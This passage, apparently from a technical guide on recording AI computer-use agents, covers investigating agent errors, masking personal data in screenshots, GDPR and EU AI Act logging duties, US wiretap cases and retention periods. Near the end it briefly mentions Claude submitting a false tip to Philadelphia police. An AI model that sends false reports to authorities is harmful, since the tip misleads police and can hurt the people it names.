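The second decision is the clue, because the answer should have been "Yes". There is no screenshot because nothing failed. The investigator opens version 3.2.1 of the script and finds that it copies the number next to the word "Amount". The supplier recently changed its invoice layout and now uses that word for the net amount. Running the script on the saved invoice in a test system gives 1,500 every time. The bot probably made the same mistake on every invoice from this supplier since the change, so the company can then look for them all.

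Finally, suppose an agent entered the invoice total. Its log shows that it clicked the field "Total", typed "1500" and clicked "Save", with the explanation "The invoice amount is 1,500." The invoice gives the total as 1,800, but the archived screenshot shows only the top of the page, and the total was further down. The driver didn't send the document's text either, so the model never received the correct number. An investigator who compares only the log and the invoice may conclude that the model misread the total.

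| | Employee | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Named person | Robot AP-03 | Agent's own account, and the person it worked for |
| What determined the steps | The employee's judgement | Script version 3.2.1 | Model version, instructions and observations |
| Evidence of the input | Video of the invoice | Work-item number and the saved invoice | The exact image sent to the model |
| Evidence of the steps | Video and keystrokes | Two logged decisions | Each action, with the element and typed text |
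| How to find the cause | Ask the employee | Read the script and run it again | Check what the model received, then rerun it several times |
| Likely fix | Training | Correct the script | Send the whole invoice to the model |

The investigator can test the explanation for the agent's mistake by rerunning the model on the archived input and then on the whole invoice, as in the earlier Riverside banner example. Without the archived screenshot, the investigator wouldn't know what to change. The same screenshot may also show the supplier's address and bank details, which aren't in the bot's four lines.

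## Masking personal data in screen captures

Screen captures often include personal data unrelated to the agent's task. While an agent books a flu vaccination on the patient's own computer, a notification might show the first line of a message from the patient's sister, and an open tab might be titled "Your blood test results". The form itself may contain a date of birth, a list of medicines and a card number, and the log of typed text may contain the password for the clinic's website. If the driver records every step, all of this ends up in files that people can copy and search, including the message from the sister, who doesn't know that an agent is running.

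Masking means hiding personal or secret data in a capture before anyone stores it or looks at it.

### Session-replay scripts in 2017

Website owners had this problem long before developers of AI agents did. *No Boundaries* (2017), a Princeton University study by Steven Englehardt, Gunes Acar and Arvind Narayanan, reported that 482 of 50,000 popular websites had scripts that record visitors' sessions, much as rrweb does.

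The companies behind the scripts automatically excluded password fields, but this rule missed login forms that show the password as the visitor types it, because those forms use an ordinary text field. Site owners could also manually mark other items for masking. Walgreens, a US pharmacy chain, had done this extensively, but its recordings still contained customers' names together with their medical conditions and prescriptions.

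Masking personal data is harder for an agent's operator than for Walgreens, which knew its own pages. A browser agent may visit sites the operator has never seen, so the operator can't mark the fields that need masking in advance.

### Computer History

A log without images can still contain personal data. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI released Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac that lets ChatGPT look up what the user was doing earlier. It records a person rather than an agent, but the data resembles an agent's log. OpenAI (2026) describes the contents as "interaction events" and excludes screenshots, screen recordings, sound and private browsing.

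Computer History replaced Chronicle, which did capture the screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the older feature sent selected frames and text extracted from screenshots to OpenAI's servers, which summarized them. The feature deleted captures older than six hours, but only while it was running.

ChatGPT's new feature records clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and changes of application, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*. It gets them through the Mac's accessibility system, which, according to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, also supplies window titles, blocks of text, image captions and the names of clicked elements. The feature does not read password fields that show dots. In one test by forensic researchers, two hours of ordinary use produced about 3,500 events, or one every two seconds.

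ChatGPT condenses the events into text files. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* prints part of an almost 700-word file covering ten minutes of writing an article. The file names a colleague the writer had briefly exchanged messages with, and mentions a visit to the app's settings and a screenshot waiting to be uploaded. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce 48 files and about 33,600 words.

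The raw events stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI processes them on its servers and says it doesn't keep them there afterwards unless the law requires it. The summaries remain until the user deletes them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. They are easier to read than the raw events, and they are unencrypted, so other programs running under the same account may be able to read them. Kaspersky also notes that if someone sends the user a disappearing message, the copy in these files can outlast it.

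The feature is off by default, and in business accounts an administrator has to allow it first. Users can exclude applications and websites, and IT Brief Australia reports that they can erase the last ten minutes, hour or day. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells them to pause collection for sensitive work or communications unless the people involved have agreed. The hosting company Cyberdine Systems objects in *ChatGPT protokolliert mit* that an employee would then have to ask every colleague, customer and supplier in advance, which is impossible on a normal working day. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to an agent that reads someone's email. But a person has to remember to pause the recording, while an agent's driver can at least do it automatically whenever a messaging program is in the foreground.

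### Keeping data out of the capture

The most dependable way to protect data is not to capture it. If the agent runs on a fresh virtual machine with no mail program, the recording can't include an email from the user's sister. If a task requires a login, Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges. On a clinic's website, this account could be able to book appointments but not open test results. Capturing only the browser viewport also leaves out other windows and the titles of other tabs, but it misses native dialogs too.

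People who record demonstrations for agents must take the same care. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) describes Record & Replay, which turns a recorded workflow into reusable instructions, and tells users to keep recordings focused on the workflow and leave out secrets.

None of these measures removes data that the task needs, such as the patient's date of birth. On a site with a known structure, the recorder can use a DOM rule to exclude such fields before it stores anything. The rule can list either the fields to hide or the fields to keep. Listing the fields to keep is safer because a new field stays hidden until someone adds it. The Walgreens recordings leaked data that nobody had marked for hiding.

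DOM rules can also mask screenshots. The driver looks up the field's bounds and covers that area with a solid box, which Playwright's screenshot function can do by itself. If the driver adds the box after taking the screenshot, the box may cover the wrong area because the page moved in between. The driver can check the bounds before and after the capture and take a new screenshot if they differ.

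### Finding private text in an image

A DOM rule can't find text in a canvas, a scanned letter or a remote desktop. For these, the driver has to search the image itself, in four steps:

1. Text recognition finds the words in the image and the box around each one.
2. Entity detection joins the words into lines and looks for private data. Phone and card numbers have recognisable patterns, while names and illnesses usually need a language model.
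3. The driver maps each match back to the boxes of the words it came from.
4. It fills those boxes with a solid colour and saves the result as a new image.

Suppose text recognition returns these words from the clinic's form:

| Word | Left, top, width, height |
|---|---|
| Mobile: | 350, 300, 54, 16 |
| 07700 | 412, 300, 48, 16 |
| 900123 | 466, 300, 58, 16 |

The detector recognises "07700 900123" as a phone number. The two boxes together run from (412, 300) to (524, 316). The driver adds a 4-pixel margin, in case a box cuts off the edge of a digit, and fills the area from (408, 296) to (528, 320).

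Masking can fail at each step. If text recognition reads a zero in a sensitive number as the letter O, the number may no longer match the pattern. If the number continues on the next line, the detector may process the two parts separately and flag neither. Even when the match is correct, a badly placed box can leave the last digit visible.

Pattern matching also doesn't account for context. A clinic's public address and a patient's private one may appear on the same page and match the same pattern. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does use context. It examines the screenshot locally, looks up rules for that user and task, and decides whether to allow the image, mask it or ask the user. When users correct a decision, the program can turn the correction into a new rule, which it tests before adopting.

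Zhao and colleagues compared this approach with three simpler ones: matching patterns, asking a model in the cloud, and only routing requests. These tended to ask for confirmation too often, mask too much or expose raw screenshots. The cloud approach is flawed because it may upload the whole screen to find out which parts are private. The test screens were HTML reconstructions of real interface patterns, so performance on live applications may differ.

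Pattern matching is still common. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, removes secrets that match known patterns from chats that users share, but OpenAI warns that sensitive file paths, code changes and images may remain.

### How the errors add up

Two measures describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of private items that it masks, and precision is the share of its masks that cover something private:

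$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{private items masked}}{\text{all private items}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{masks on private items}}{\text{all masks}}$$

If a detector draws 210 masks on screenshots containing 200 private items, and 190 of the masks each cover a different item, its recall is 95% and its precision is about 90%. The ten missed items remain visible. The 20 unnecessary masks may hide something an investigator needs, such as an appointment number that looks like a phone number.

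The recall of entity detection alone overstates the share of private items that get masked, because the other steps also fail on some items. If text recognition reads 99% of private items correctly, entity detection finds 97% of those, and 99% of the boxes are in the right place, overall recall is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%.

Even high recall leaves a good chance that something gets through. If a detector masks each item with probability $r$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it exposes at least one of $n$ items is

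$$P = 1 - r^n$$

If a detector has 98% recall and misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 items of personal data is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. To bring that chance below 5%, the detector would need a recall of about 99.9%.

The errors usually aren't independent. The patient's phone number might stay in the same place for 40 frames. If the frames are identical, the detector gives the same result every time, so the chance of exposure is 2%, not the 55% that the formula gives for 40 items. But if the detector misses the number, it misses it in all 40 frames. If the page scrolls a little or a cursor crosses a digit, each frame is another chance for the detector to fail, and one failure is enough to reveal the number, so the true chance is somewhere between 2% and 55%.

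The detector can also miss different items together. If it can't read the grey text on the clinic's form, it may leave every field there exposed. At 98% recall, one item in 50 is still exposed on average, but the exposed items are concentrated in fewer sessions. This makes them more harmful, because one patient's name, date of birth and card number are more useful to a thief than the same three items from three different patients.

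When the driver finds a phone number in one frame of a video, it can search the neighbouring frames for the same digits or the same patch of pixels and mask those too. It has to hold back the recording for a few seconds, because the number may appear in several frames before the detector recognises it.

An operator should measure recall on the pages its own agents visit. If the detector masks all of 149 private items from different pages, the operator can be fairly confident that recall is at least 98%, by the formula used earlier for rerunning a session.

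### Copies that the mask doesn't cover

Masking a phone number in a screenshot doesn't protect it if the recording also stores the number as text. According to AWS, an AgentCore recording includes the browser's debugging commands, with their parameters and results, as well as the DOM, form interactions and network requests, so a typed number could appear in all of them. AgentCore also uploads the recording in pieces during the session, so masking at the end would be too late to keep the raw data out of storage.

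| Copy | What might remain |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | A text box named "Mobile" with the value 07700 900123 |
| Typing action | The number or password as the argument |
| Page address | `/booking?dob=1984-03-12` |
| Network log | The submitted form, login cookies |
| Tab title or file name | "Anna Reed, blood test results" |
| Thumbnail or cropped image | A small picture made before masking |
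| Model's explanation | "I'll enter the patient's number, 07700 900123." |
| Output of text recognition | Every word on the screen, in searchable form |

The text in the last row is easy to overlook because the masking software creates it. The driver should delete that text as soon as it has drawn the boxes.

The text captured with a screenshot can also include more than the image shows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe Appshots, which attach an application's window to a chat as a screenshot with text, and warn that the text can extend beyond the visible area. A reviewer who looked only at the screenshot could approve an attachment without seeing all of it. Claude's browser tool can also read elements outside the viewport.

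When the driver finds a private value in one place, it should search the rest of the record for that value, including other spellings of it. For example, the @ in an email address often becomes "%40" in a web address. Operators can test this by filling in a form with an invented name and number that occur nowhere else, then searching all the stored files for them.

Blurring text is another common mistake. A blurred image still contains information about the letters, whereas a solid box removes it. Hill, Zhou and colleagues showed in *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (2016) that software could often recover text hidden by blurring or pixelation. For a date of birth, an attacker can draw each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century in the same font, blur them all, and see which one best matches the screen capture.

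The box also has to replace the pixels permanently. If the software stores the box as a separate layer, anyone with the file can remove it. Even when the pixels have been replaced, the saved file can contain data from the original image. In 2023, Simon Aarons and David Buchanan showed that cropped screenshots from Google's Pixel phones could still contain parts of the original picture, because the editor had written the new image over the old file without shortening the file.

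### Masking the model's view or only the archive

An operator can mask a screenshot before sending it to the model, or send the original and mask only the stored copy. Masking only the stored copy protects personal data from people who later read the archive, but the company running the model has already received it. Masking the screenshot before sending it also keeps the data from that company and from a malicious page that tries to make the agent repeat it. The driver, the software that captures screenshots for the model, is the natural place to mask them before they are sent.

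Masking can hide data that the agent needs. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), researchers masked every screenshot in experiments with Mobile-Agent-v3, a phone agent. The masks hid 1.56% of the private information in the round labelled high risk, 28.50% in the medium-risk round and 62.98% in the low-risk round. The agent succeeded more often when it could see the private information that its task required, but still less often than with nothing masked. Even information that a task doesn't strictly need seems to help an agent, perhaps because it makes the screen easier to interpret.

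The researchers also tried replacing essential values with plausible invented ones. A driver can extend this idea to typing. The model receives `[PHONE_1]` in place of the phone number and outputs a command to type `[PHONE_1]`, and the driver types the real number. The real number doesn't reach the model's provider or the log of requests. However, the model can't detect a missing digit. An invented postcode could also lead the agent to book the clinic nearest to the wrong address.

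If the driver masks only the stored copy, the archive no longer holds the model's exact input, and rerunning the model on that copy would test it on a different input from the one behind the original decision. Each stored image should therefore have a label showing whether the driver masked it before or after the model received it.

### When the masked field is in dispute

Suppose an agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic turns the patient away because the date of birth on the booking is wrong. The patient blames the agent. When the operator opens the recording, the date of birth is blacked out in both the form and the log of typed text, so the operator cannot tell whether the agent entered it incorrectly.

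Consistent placeholders preserve some of this evidence. The driver replaces each private value with a label and uses the same label whenever that value appears again in the session:

```
10:14:02  patient's profile         [DATE_1]
10:14:12  type into "Date of birth" [DATE_1]
10:14:13  field "Date of birth"     [DATE_2]
```

The agent typed the date from the profile, but the field then contained a different one. The reader can infer that the page probably changed it without knowing either date. But the driver needs a rule for when two values count as the same. If it treats "12/03/1984" and "03/12/1984" as the same date, it hides a confusion of day and month, which may be the mistake in dispute.

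Another option is to store a hash of the original value. If the patient later states their date of birth, the operator can hash it and check that the two hashes match. But anyone who reads a plain hash of a date of birth can recover the date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, which takes a fraction of a second. The driver should instead use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key separate from the archive.

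A hash of the whole original screenshot has the same weakness, though exploiting it takes more skill. Someone with the masked image could fill in each possible date, reproducing the original pixels exactly, and compare each result's hash with the original's. The driver can prevent this by adding a long random number to the image before hashing and keeping that number secret.

Only the original shows what the field contained if nobody can suggest the right value. The driver can encrypt the unmasked screenshot and require two people to approve its opening. It generates a random key $k$ for the session and a second random number $k_1$ of the same length, then computes

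$$k_2 = k \oplus k_1$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person, such as the clinic's privacy officer, holds $k_1$, and someone outside the team that runs the agent holds $k_2$. Either number alone reveals nothing about the key. Together they restore it, because $k = k_1 \oplus k_2$. The driver deletes its own copies after the session, so an attacker who later takes over the agent's machine can't open old recordings.

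| | Solid box only | Placeholder | Keyed hash | Sealed original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the typed date match the profile? | Unknown | Yes or no | Yes or no, if the driver hashed both | Yes or no |
| What date did the agent type? | Unknown | Unknown | Only by testing a suggested date | Readable |
| Can an investigator undo an unnecessary mask? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What must the operator protect? | Nothing further | Any list linking labels to values | The key | Both halves of the key and the encrypted files |

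An operator who keeps sealed originals can set the detector to mask aggressively and accept low precision, because two people can still recover an appointment number that the detector mistook for a phone number. Without sealed originals, every unnecessary mask destroys evidence, which is a reason to mask less. Placeholders are still worth using, since reviewers can answer many questions from them without opening the seal.

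The main drawback of this approach is that the operator still holds all the personal data. The two people might also agree to a request too readily, and if one of them loses their half of the key, the evidence is gone. A separate key for each session limits the harm from a careless approval to one recording. It also makes deletion easier, because destroying every copy of either half makes the original unreadable, even in backups that the operator can't easily edit.

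## Data protection law and retained recordings

Data protection law still applies to an encrypted recording, because someone can still open it. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person. The operator has to justify both recording an agent and how long it keeps the recording. The GDPR doesn't ban these recordings or set a number of days for keeping them.

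### One email, four people

Suppose a furniture shop in Ireland uses an agent to answer its customers' emails. The agent works in the mailbox of Aoife, who runs customer service. Her colleague Tom approves refunds and takes over when the agent gets stuck. The shop records every session, including screenshots, typed text and the model's input. One company provides the model, and another, the host, stores the recordings.

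A customer writes to postpone the delivery of a sofa because she is going into hospital for a hip operation. She adds that her neighbour Sean has a key, and gives his phone number. The agent changes the date and replies. The recording now contains data about four people:

| Person | In the recording |
|---|---|
| Aoife, the user | Her account, and any private message on the screen |
| The customer | Her name, address, order and operation |
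| Sean, a bystander | His name, his number and the fact that he has a key |
| Tom, the supervisor | When he approved a refund, how long he took and what he corrected |

Sean may not know that the shop exists, let alone that it uses an agent. Tom's data is easy to overlook because the shop meant to record the agent, not him.

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. The shop is a controller because it chose to use the agent and record its actions. The host is a processor if it only stores recordings on the shop's instructions. The model provider is also a processor if it uses the screenshots only to run the model. The shop needs a contract with each processor that sets out its instructions.

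These roles depend on what a company does, even if the contract says otherwise. If the host uses the recordings to train its own fault detector, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A provider can also be a processor when it answers a request and a controller when it decides to check requests for abuse. A software vendor that never receives the shop's data is neither a controller nor a processor.

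### Why the shop may record, and how much

The shop needs a lawful basis for each use of the data. Its contract with the customer covers changing the delivery date, but the shop could do that without recording the session, so the most plausible basis for the recording is "legitimate interests". The shop must have a real interest, such as finding out why the agent made a mistake, and must need the recording for that purpose. The interests of the people in the recording must not outweigh the shop's interest. Those people can also object, and the shop then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

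Consent is a poor legal basis for these recordings because the shop can't ask Sean before his number appears on the screen, and employees may agree only because they are afraid to refuse.

The shop also has to define the purpose of the recordings in advance. If it records sessions to investigate the agent's mistakes, it can't simply use them later to rank Tom against his colleagues. Training a new agent on the recordings is also a different purpose, so the shop would have to check whether it is compatible with the original one.

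Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. A text log of every session, with screenshots only around refunds and sent emails, would explain many of the agent's mistakes. If the shop wants screenshots of everything, it should be able to say which mistakes the smaller record would leave unexplained. The cut-off invoice described earlier is one example, but it supports keeping the model's input, not recording the rest of Aoife's desktop.

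The storage rule follows the same logic: the shop must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs it for the purpose.

### Health data in a screenshot

The customer's operation raises a harder problem, because the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A screenshot of an inbox closely fits that description.

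One exception covers data needed for a legal claim, and it would probably let the shop keep the session if the customer sued over the delivery. It is much less clear that the shop could record all its sessions in case one ends in court. Explicit consent is another exception, but the customer didn't agree to a recording by mentioning her operation in an email.

The shop can mask health details before it stores the image, though masking will miss some. It can also pause screenshots when the agent opens an email that a filter has marked as medical, and keep only the list of actions. Neither measure fully solves the problem, which affects any recorder that captures everything on the screen.

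### Notice, security and the impact assessment

The shop has to tell people about the recording. It can tell customers in the privacy notice and in a line in the automatic reply, although the reply comes after their first email. Because the shop got Sean's data from someone else, it doesn't have to contact him individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but it then has to protect his interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The shop should give Aoife and Tom written notice of the recording before it starts, including whether anyone will use it to assess their work.

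The recordings also need security that matches the risk, including the limits on viewing described earlier. If someone steals the archive, the shop normally has 72 hours after discovering the theft to report it to the regulator.

The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting a project that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the recording, explains why the shop needs it, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. The shop almost certainly needs one because it systematically records employees and will probably capture health data. The assessment is also a good place to compare full recording with the text log and explain the choice.

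### Requests to see or delete a recording

Everyone in a recording can ask for a copy of their data. The shop has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. In a 2023 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a copy must be faithful and intelligible, and that this can require providing extracts from documents. The customer is therefore entitled to the screenshots of her email if she needs them to understand her data, but not automatically to the whole video.

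When a customer requests her recordings, the shop must first find them, which is hard because a video has no searchable names. The driver can label each session with an order number and start a new file for every email, so that nobody has to extract one customer's part from an hour of video. The shop may also have to mask other people before it hands over the images. It has little reason to hide Sean's number from the customer who supplied it, but more reason to hide the next email in the inbox. Tom can make a request too, and he may appear in thousands of sessions.

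The right to erasure has exceptions. If the customer disputes a refund, the shop can keep the relevant session for the claim, but should stop using it for anything else. If no exception applies, the shop has to delete the video, thumbnails, exported files and extracted text, and tell the host and the model provider to do the same.

Deleting an image can break the hash chain that protects a log. If the driver puts only a keyed hash of each image in the chain, the shop can delete the image and the rest of the log will still pass verification.

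### The French fine

On 19 December 2024, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for using software that took screenshots of its employees' computers. Botchorichvili's *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor. According to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), it ran on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 and took screenshots at intervals that management chose. The software also recorded periods of inactivity, and the company filmed its staff continuously.

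The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists six GDPR articles in the case, covering minimisation, lawful basis, notice, security and the impact assessment. The furniture shop has to deal with all of these. Some of the company's failures were basic. For instance, it relied on oral notice to its employees, and several people shared an administrator account.

The amount is a poor guide to what other companies might pay, since the CNIL took account of this company's small size and turnover (Lewis Silkin, *Property watch*, 2025). A year earlier, the CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its monitoring of employees. According to Freshfields' *What Amazon's fine for "excessively intrusive" employee monitoring tells us about workforce*, the CNIL considered it excessive to keep detailed indicators on each worker for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough.

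In both cases, the company set out to monitor its staff. The furniture shop is in a better position because Tom appears in its recordings only incidentally. It would lose much of that advantage if a manager started using the approval times in Tom's performance review.

### Regulators on AI agents

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). As Lewis Silkin explains, ICO guidance requires screen captures of workers to be necessary, proportionate and transparent. In January 2026 the ICO also published a Tech Futures report on agentic AI, which looks ahead at the technology and isn't formal guidance. The report emphasises that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The risks it identifies include purposes so broad that an agent can do almost anything with the data, and confusion over who the controller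 is when several companies supply parts of one agent.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agentic AI in February 2026, with advice on what an agent keeps in its memory. This advice matters for recordings because an agent's notes can preserve a customer's details after the screenshots are gone. The Dutch authority warned in the same month against running OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. Operators who follow that warning also have less sensitive data to mask in their recordings.

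### The logs that the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some organisations to keep logs. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the three main logging provisions.

| Provision | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers of these systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
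| Article 26(6) | Deployers, meaning organisations that use these systems | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

Both retention rules set a minimum of six months and require the period to suit the system's intended purpose. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three purposes the logs should serve: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring by the deployer.

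Most agents that answer emails aren't high-risk. AI systems can be high-risk if they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act. Examples in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. AI in regulated products, such as a safety component of a medical device, can also be high-risk. An agent that postpones sofa deliveries probably fits neither category. One that sorts job applications probably falls under Annex III, as would software that analysed the shop's recordings to evaluate Tom's performance.

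The 2026 amendments to the AI Act mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this doesn't make an agent high-risk. The Act's duties for deployers also don't apply to someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a patient who books a vaccination with their own agent doesn't have to keep logs under the Act.

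The amendments delayed the logging rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents' models change often, and it isn't obvious whether switching to a newer version counts as a significant change.

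For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. That power doesn't extend to the deployer's duty in Article 26.

The Act sets detailed minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that what to log depends on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. Technical standards might eventually provide more detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

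Article 12 does not specifically require screenshots or video. A text log of events could be enough if it shows what the agent did, though a log containing only coordinates would hardly help anyone identify a risk.

If a product deletes its logs after seven days but the deployer can change that setting, the logs probably count as "under their control", so a deployer of a high-risk system would have to change the setting.

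### When one law says keep and another says delete

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they seem to. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". activeMind.legal's *Article 19* contains the same exception for providers. The amended Act also states that, apart from two specific provisions, it doesn't affect the GDPR.

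An operator therefore can't cite the six months as permission to keep every screenshot that long. But for the logs the Act requires, the operator has a firmer lawful basis than legitimate interests, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation.

Suppose the furniture shop also uses an agent to sort job applications, and a session takes place on 10 January 2028. The shop could keep the text log until at least 10 July, with application numbers instead of names, and delete the screenshots on 9 February unless an applicant has complained. If the text log doesn't show why the agent rejected someone, the shop would need to keep the relevant screenshots for longer or improve the log.

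### Wiretap claims in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and many lawsuits over website recording rely on wiretap laws written for telephones. Federal law generally allows one party to a communication to record it or consent to its recording, unless the purpose is a crime or another wrongful act. California and Pennsylvania usually require everyone's consent. In California a claimant can seek $5,000 per violation, so a case involving thousands of visitors can become very expensive.

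In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a visitor to a pet-supply shop's website sued over Clarity, a Microsoft tool that records visitors' clicks and mouse movements for replay. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her case because she hadn't shown the concrete harm that federal courts require. The judges compared the tool to a shop assistant who watches which aisles are popular. Two other appeals courts had rejected session-replay cases on similar grounds in *Jones v. Bloomingdales.com* (2024) and *Cook v. GameStop* (2025).

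These rulings concern who can sue in federal court, not whether session replay is lawful, and state courts can apply looser rules. Popa also hadn't identified any embarrassing or otherwise private information in the recording. Someone who had typed a list of medicines into a clinic's form would have a stronger case.

The wiretap laws themselves are uncertain. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (October 2025), which concerned Meta's tracking code on a health website, a federal judge in California ruled for the website's owner because Meta hadn't read the messages in transit. The judge also urged the state's legislature to rewrite the law. Earlier that year, in *Ambriz v. Google*, another judge in the same court had let a claim go ahead over AI software that listened to customer-service calls. The judge found that Google's ability to use the calls for its own purposes was enough at that stage.

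Recording one's own agent differs from recording a visitor, because the agent isn't a person with a privacy claim and its operator knows about the recording, but other people in the session may have one. A wiretap claim looks weak when the agent opens an email that has already arrived, because the shop is the recipient and nobody is intercepting the message in transit. The claim looks stronger if the agent chats live with a customer in California while the host receives the screen as it changes. The shop is a party to that conversation, but a court might treat the host as an eavesdropper, especially if its contract lets it use the recordings for its own products. A notice at the start of the chat and a contract that forbids such use would both reduce the risk.

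When an agent visits a website that uses session replay, the site records the agent, along with any personal data the agent types. For example, a patient's date of birth can end up in a recording made by a site the patient never visited. Courts have not yet worked out the legal consequences.

### What the providers keep

A deletion schedule works only if it covers the copies held by other companies. The documentation for the main products is not very helpful on this point.

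| Product | What it covers | Stated period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser tool | Screenshots, page text and tab details sent to the model | Anthropic's standard policy, or a zero-data-retention agreement |
| OpenAI's computer use | Screenshots and page text sent to the model | Depends on OpenAI's data controls |
| Microsoft's Copilot Studio | Detailed logs in the customer's own database | 7 days by default, adjustable up to forever |
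| Cloudflare's session recording | DOM recordings for the customer to watch | 30 days |

The first two rows describe what a model provider may keep after it answers a request, while the last two describe recordings made for the customer. So a shorter period in one row doesn't mean that company protects privacy better.

According to Anthropic, the browser session, downloads and uploaded files stay with Anthropic's customer, and the model provider receives only what the driver returns. The tool's documentation doesn't give a retention period in days and refers readers to a separate page. Anthropic also tells developers to inform end users of the risks and get their consent. At the furniture shop, the end user is Aoife, so her consent wouldn't cover the shop's customer or Sean.

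OpenAI warns that setting `store` to false "does not remove every form of data retention", and that images are subject to exceptions. Its short examples use that setting, but its longer sample for code execution doesn't. The longer sample refers to each previous response by an identifier, so it appears to rely on OpenAI keeping the responses between turns. A developer who copies it may choose a retention policy without noticing. The company that hosts the browser or desktop has a separate retention policy.

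Microsoft notes that Copilot Studio's option to send audit logs to the compliance service Purview is independent of the retention and screenshot settings. Users can also export session logs for offline review, and deleting the original does not delete the exported file. The shop's actual retention period therefore ends only when the last copy is deleted.

### How long to keep a recording

Suppose the furniture shop's agent handles 20,000 sessions a month, and 100 of them eventually lead to a complaint. Past complaints suggest how many would arrive while the recording still exists:

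| Retention | Recordings held at any time | Complaints covered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20,000 | 90 |
| 90 days | 60,000 | 97 |
| 180 days | 120,000 | 99 |

Extending retention from 30 to 90 days triples the number of recordings a thief could copy and helps with seven more complaints a month. Extending it to 180 days doubles that number but helps with only two more complaints a month.

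The risk of theft is a good reason to keep recordings for only a short time. A larger archive also takes longer to search when someone asks for their data, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand parts of it. People may also be tempted to find new uses for old recordings. If Tom's manager has six months of approval times, someone will eventually propose ranking staff by them.

One reason to keep recordings for a long time is that serious complaints can arrive late. The Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false tip 81 days after it was submitted, when a 30-day archive would no longer have held the recording. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of old transcripts for similar incidents only because it still had them. Contract claims can arrive years later, and an operator that has deleted everything can't prove that its agent did nothing wrong.

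How long to keep recordings depends on what the agent does. For an agent that reschedules deliveries, 30 days of screenshots and a longer text log seem about right. An agent that moves large sums or handles medical referrals can do harm that stays hidden for months, which justifies keeping more images for longer, with stricter limits on who can open them. For both kinds of agent, a complaint should suspend deletion automatically, because someone doing it by hand may act after the recordings are gone.

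The shop can also have the agent's reply list everything it changed, such as the new delivery date and the neighbour's number. The customer can then spot a mistake and complain the same day, so the shop has less reason to keep the recording for months.
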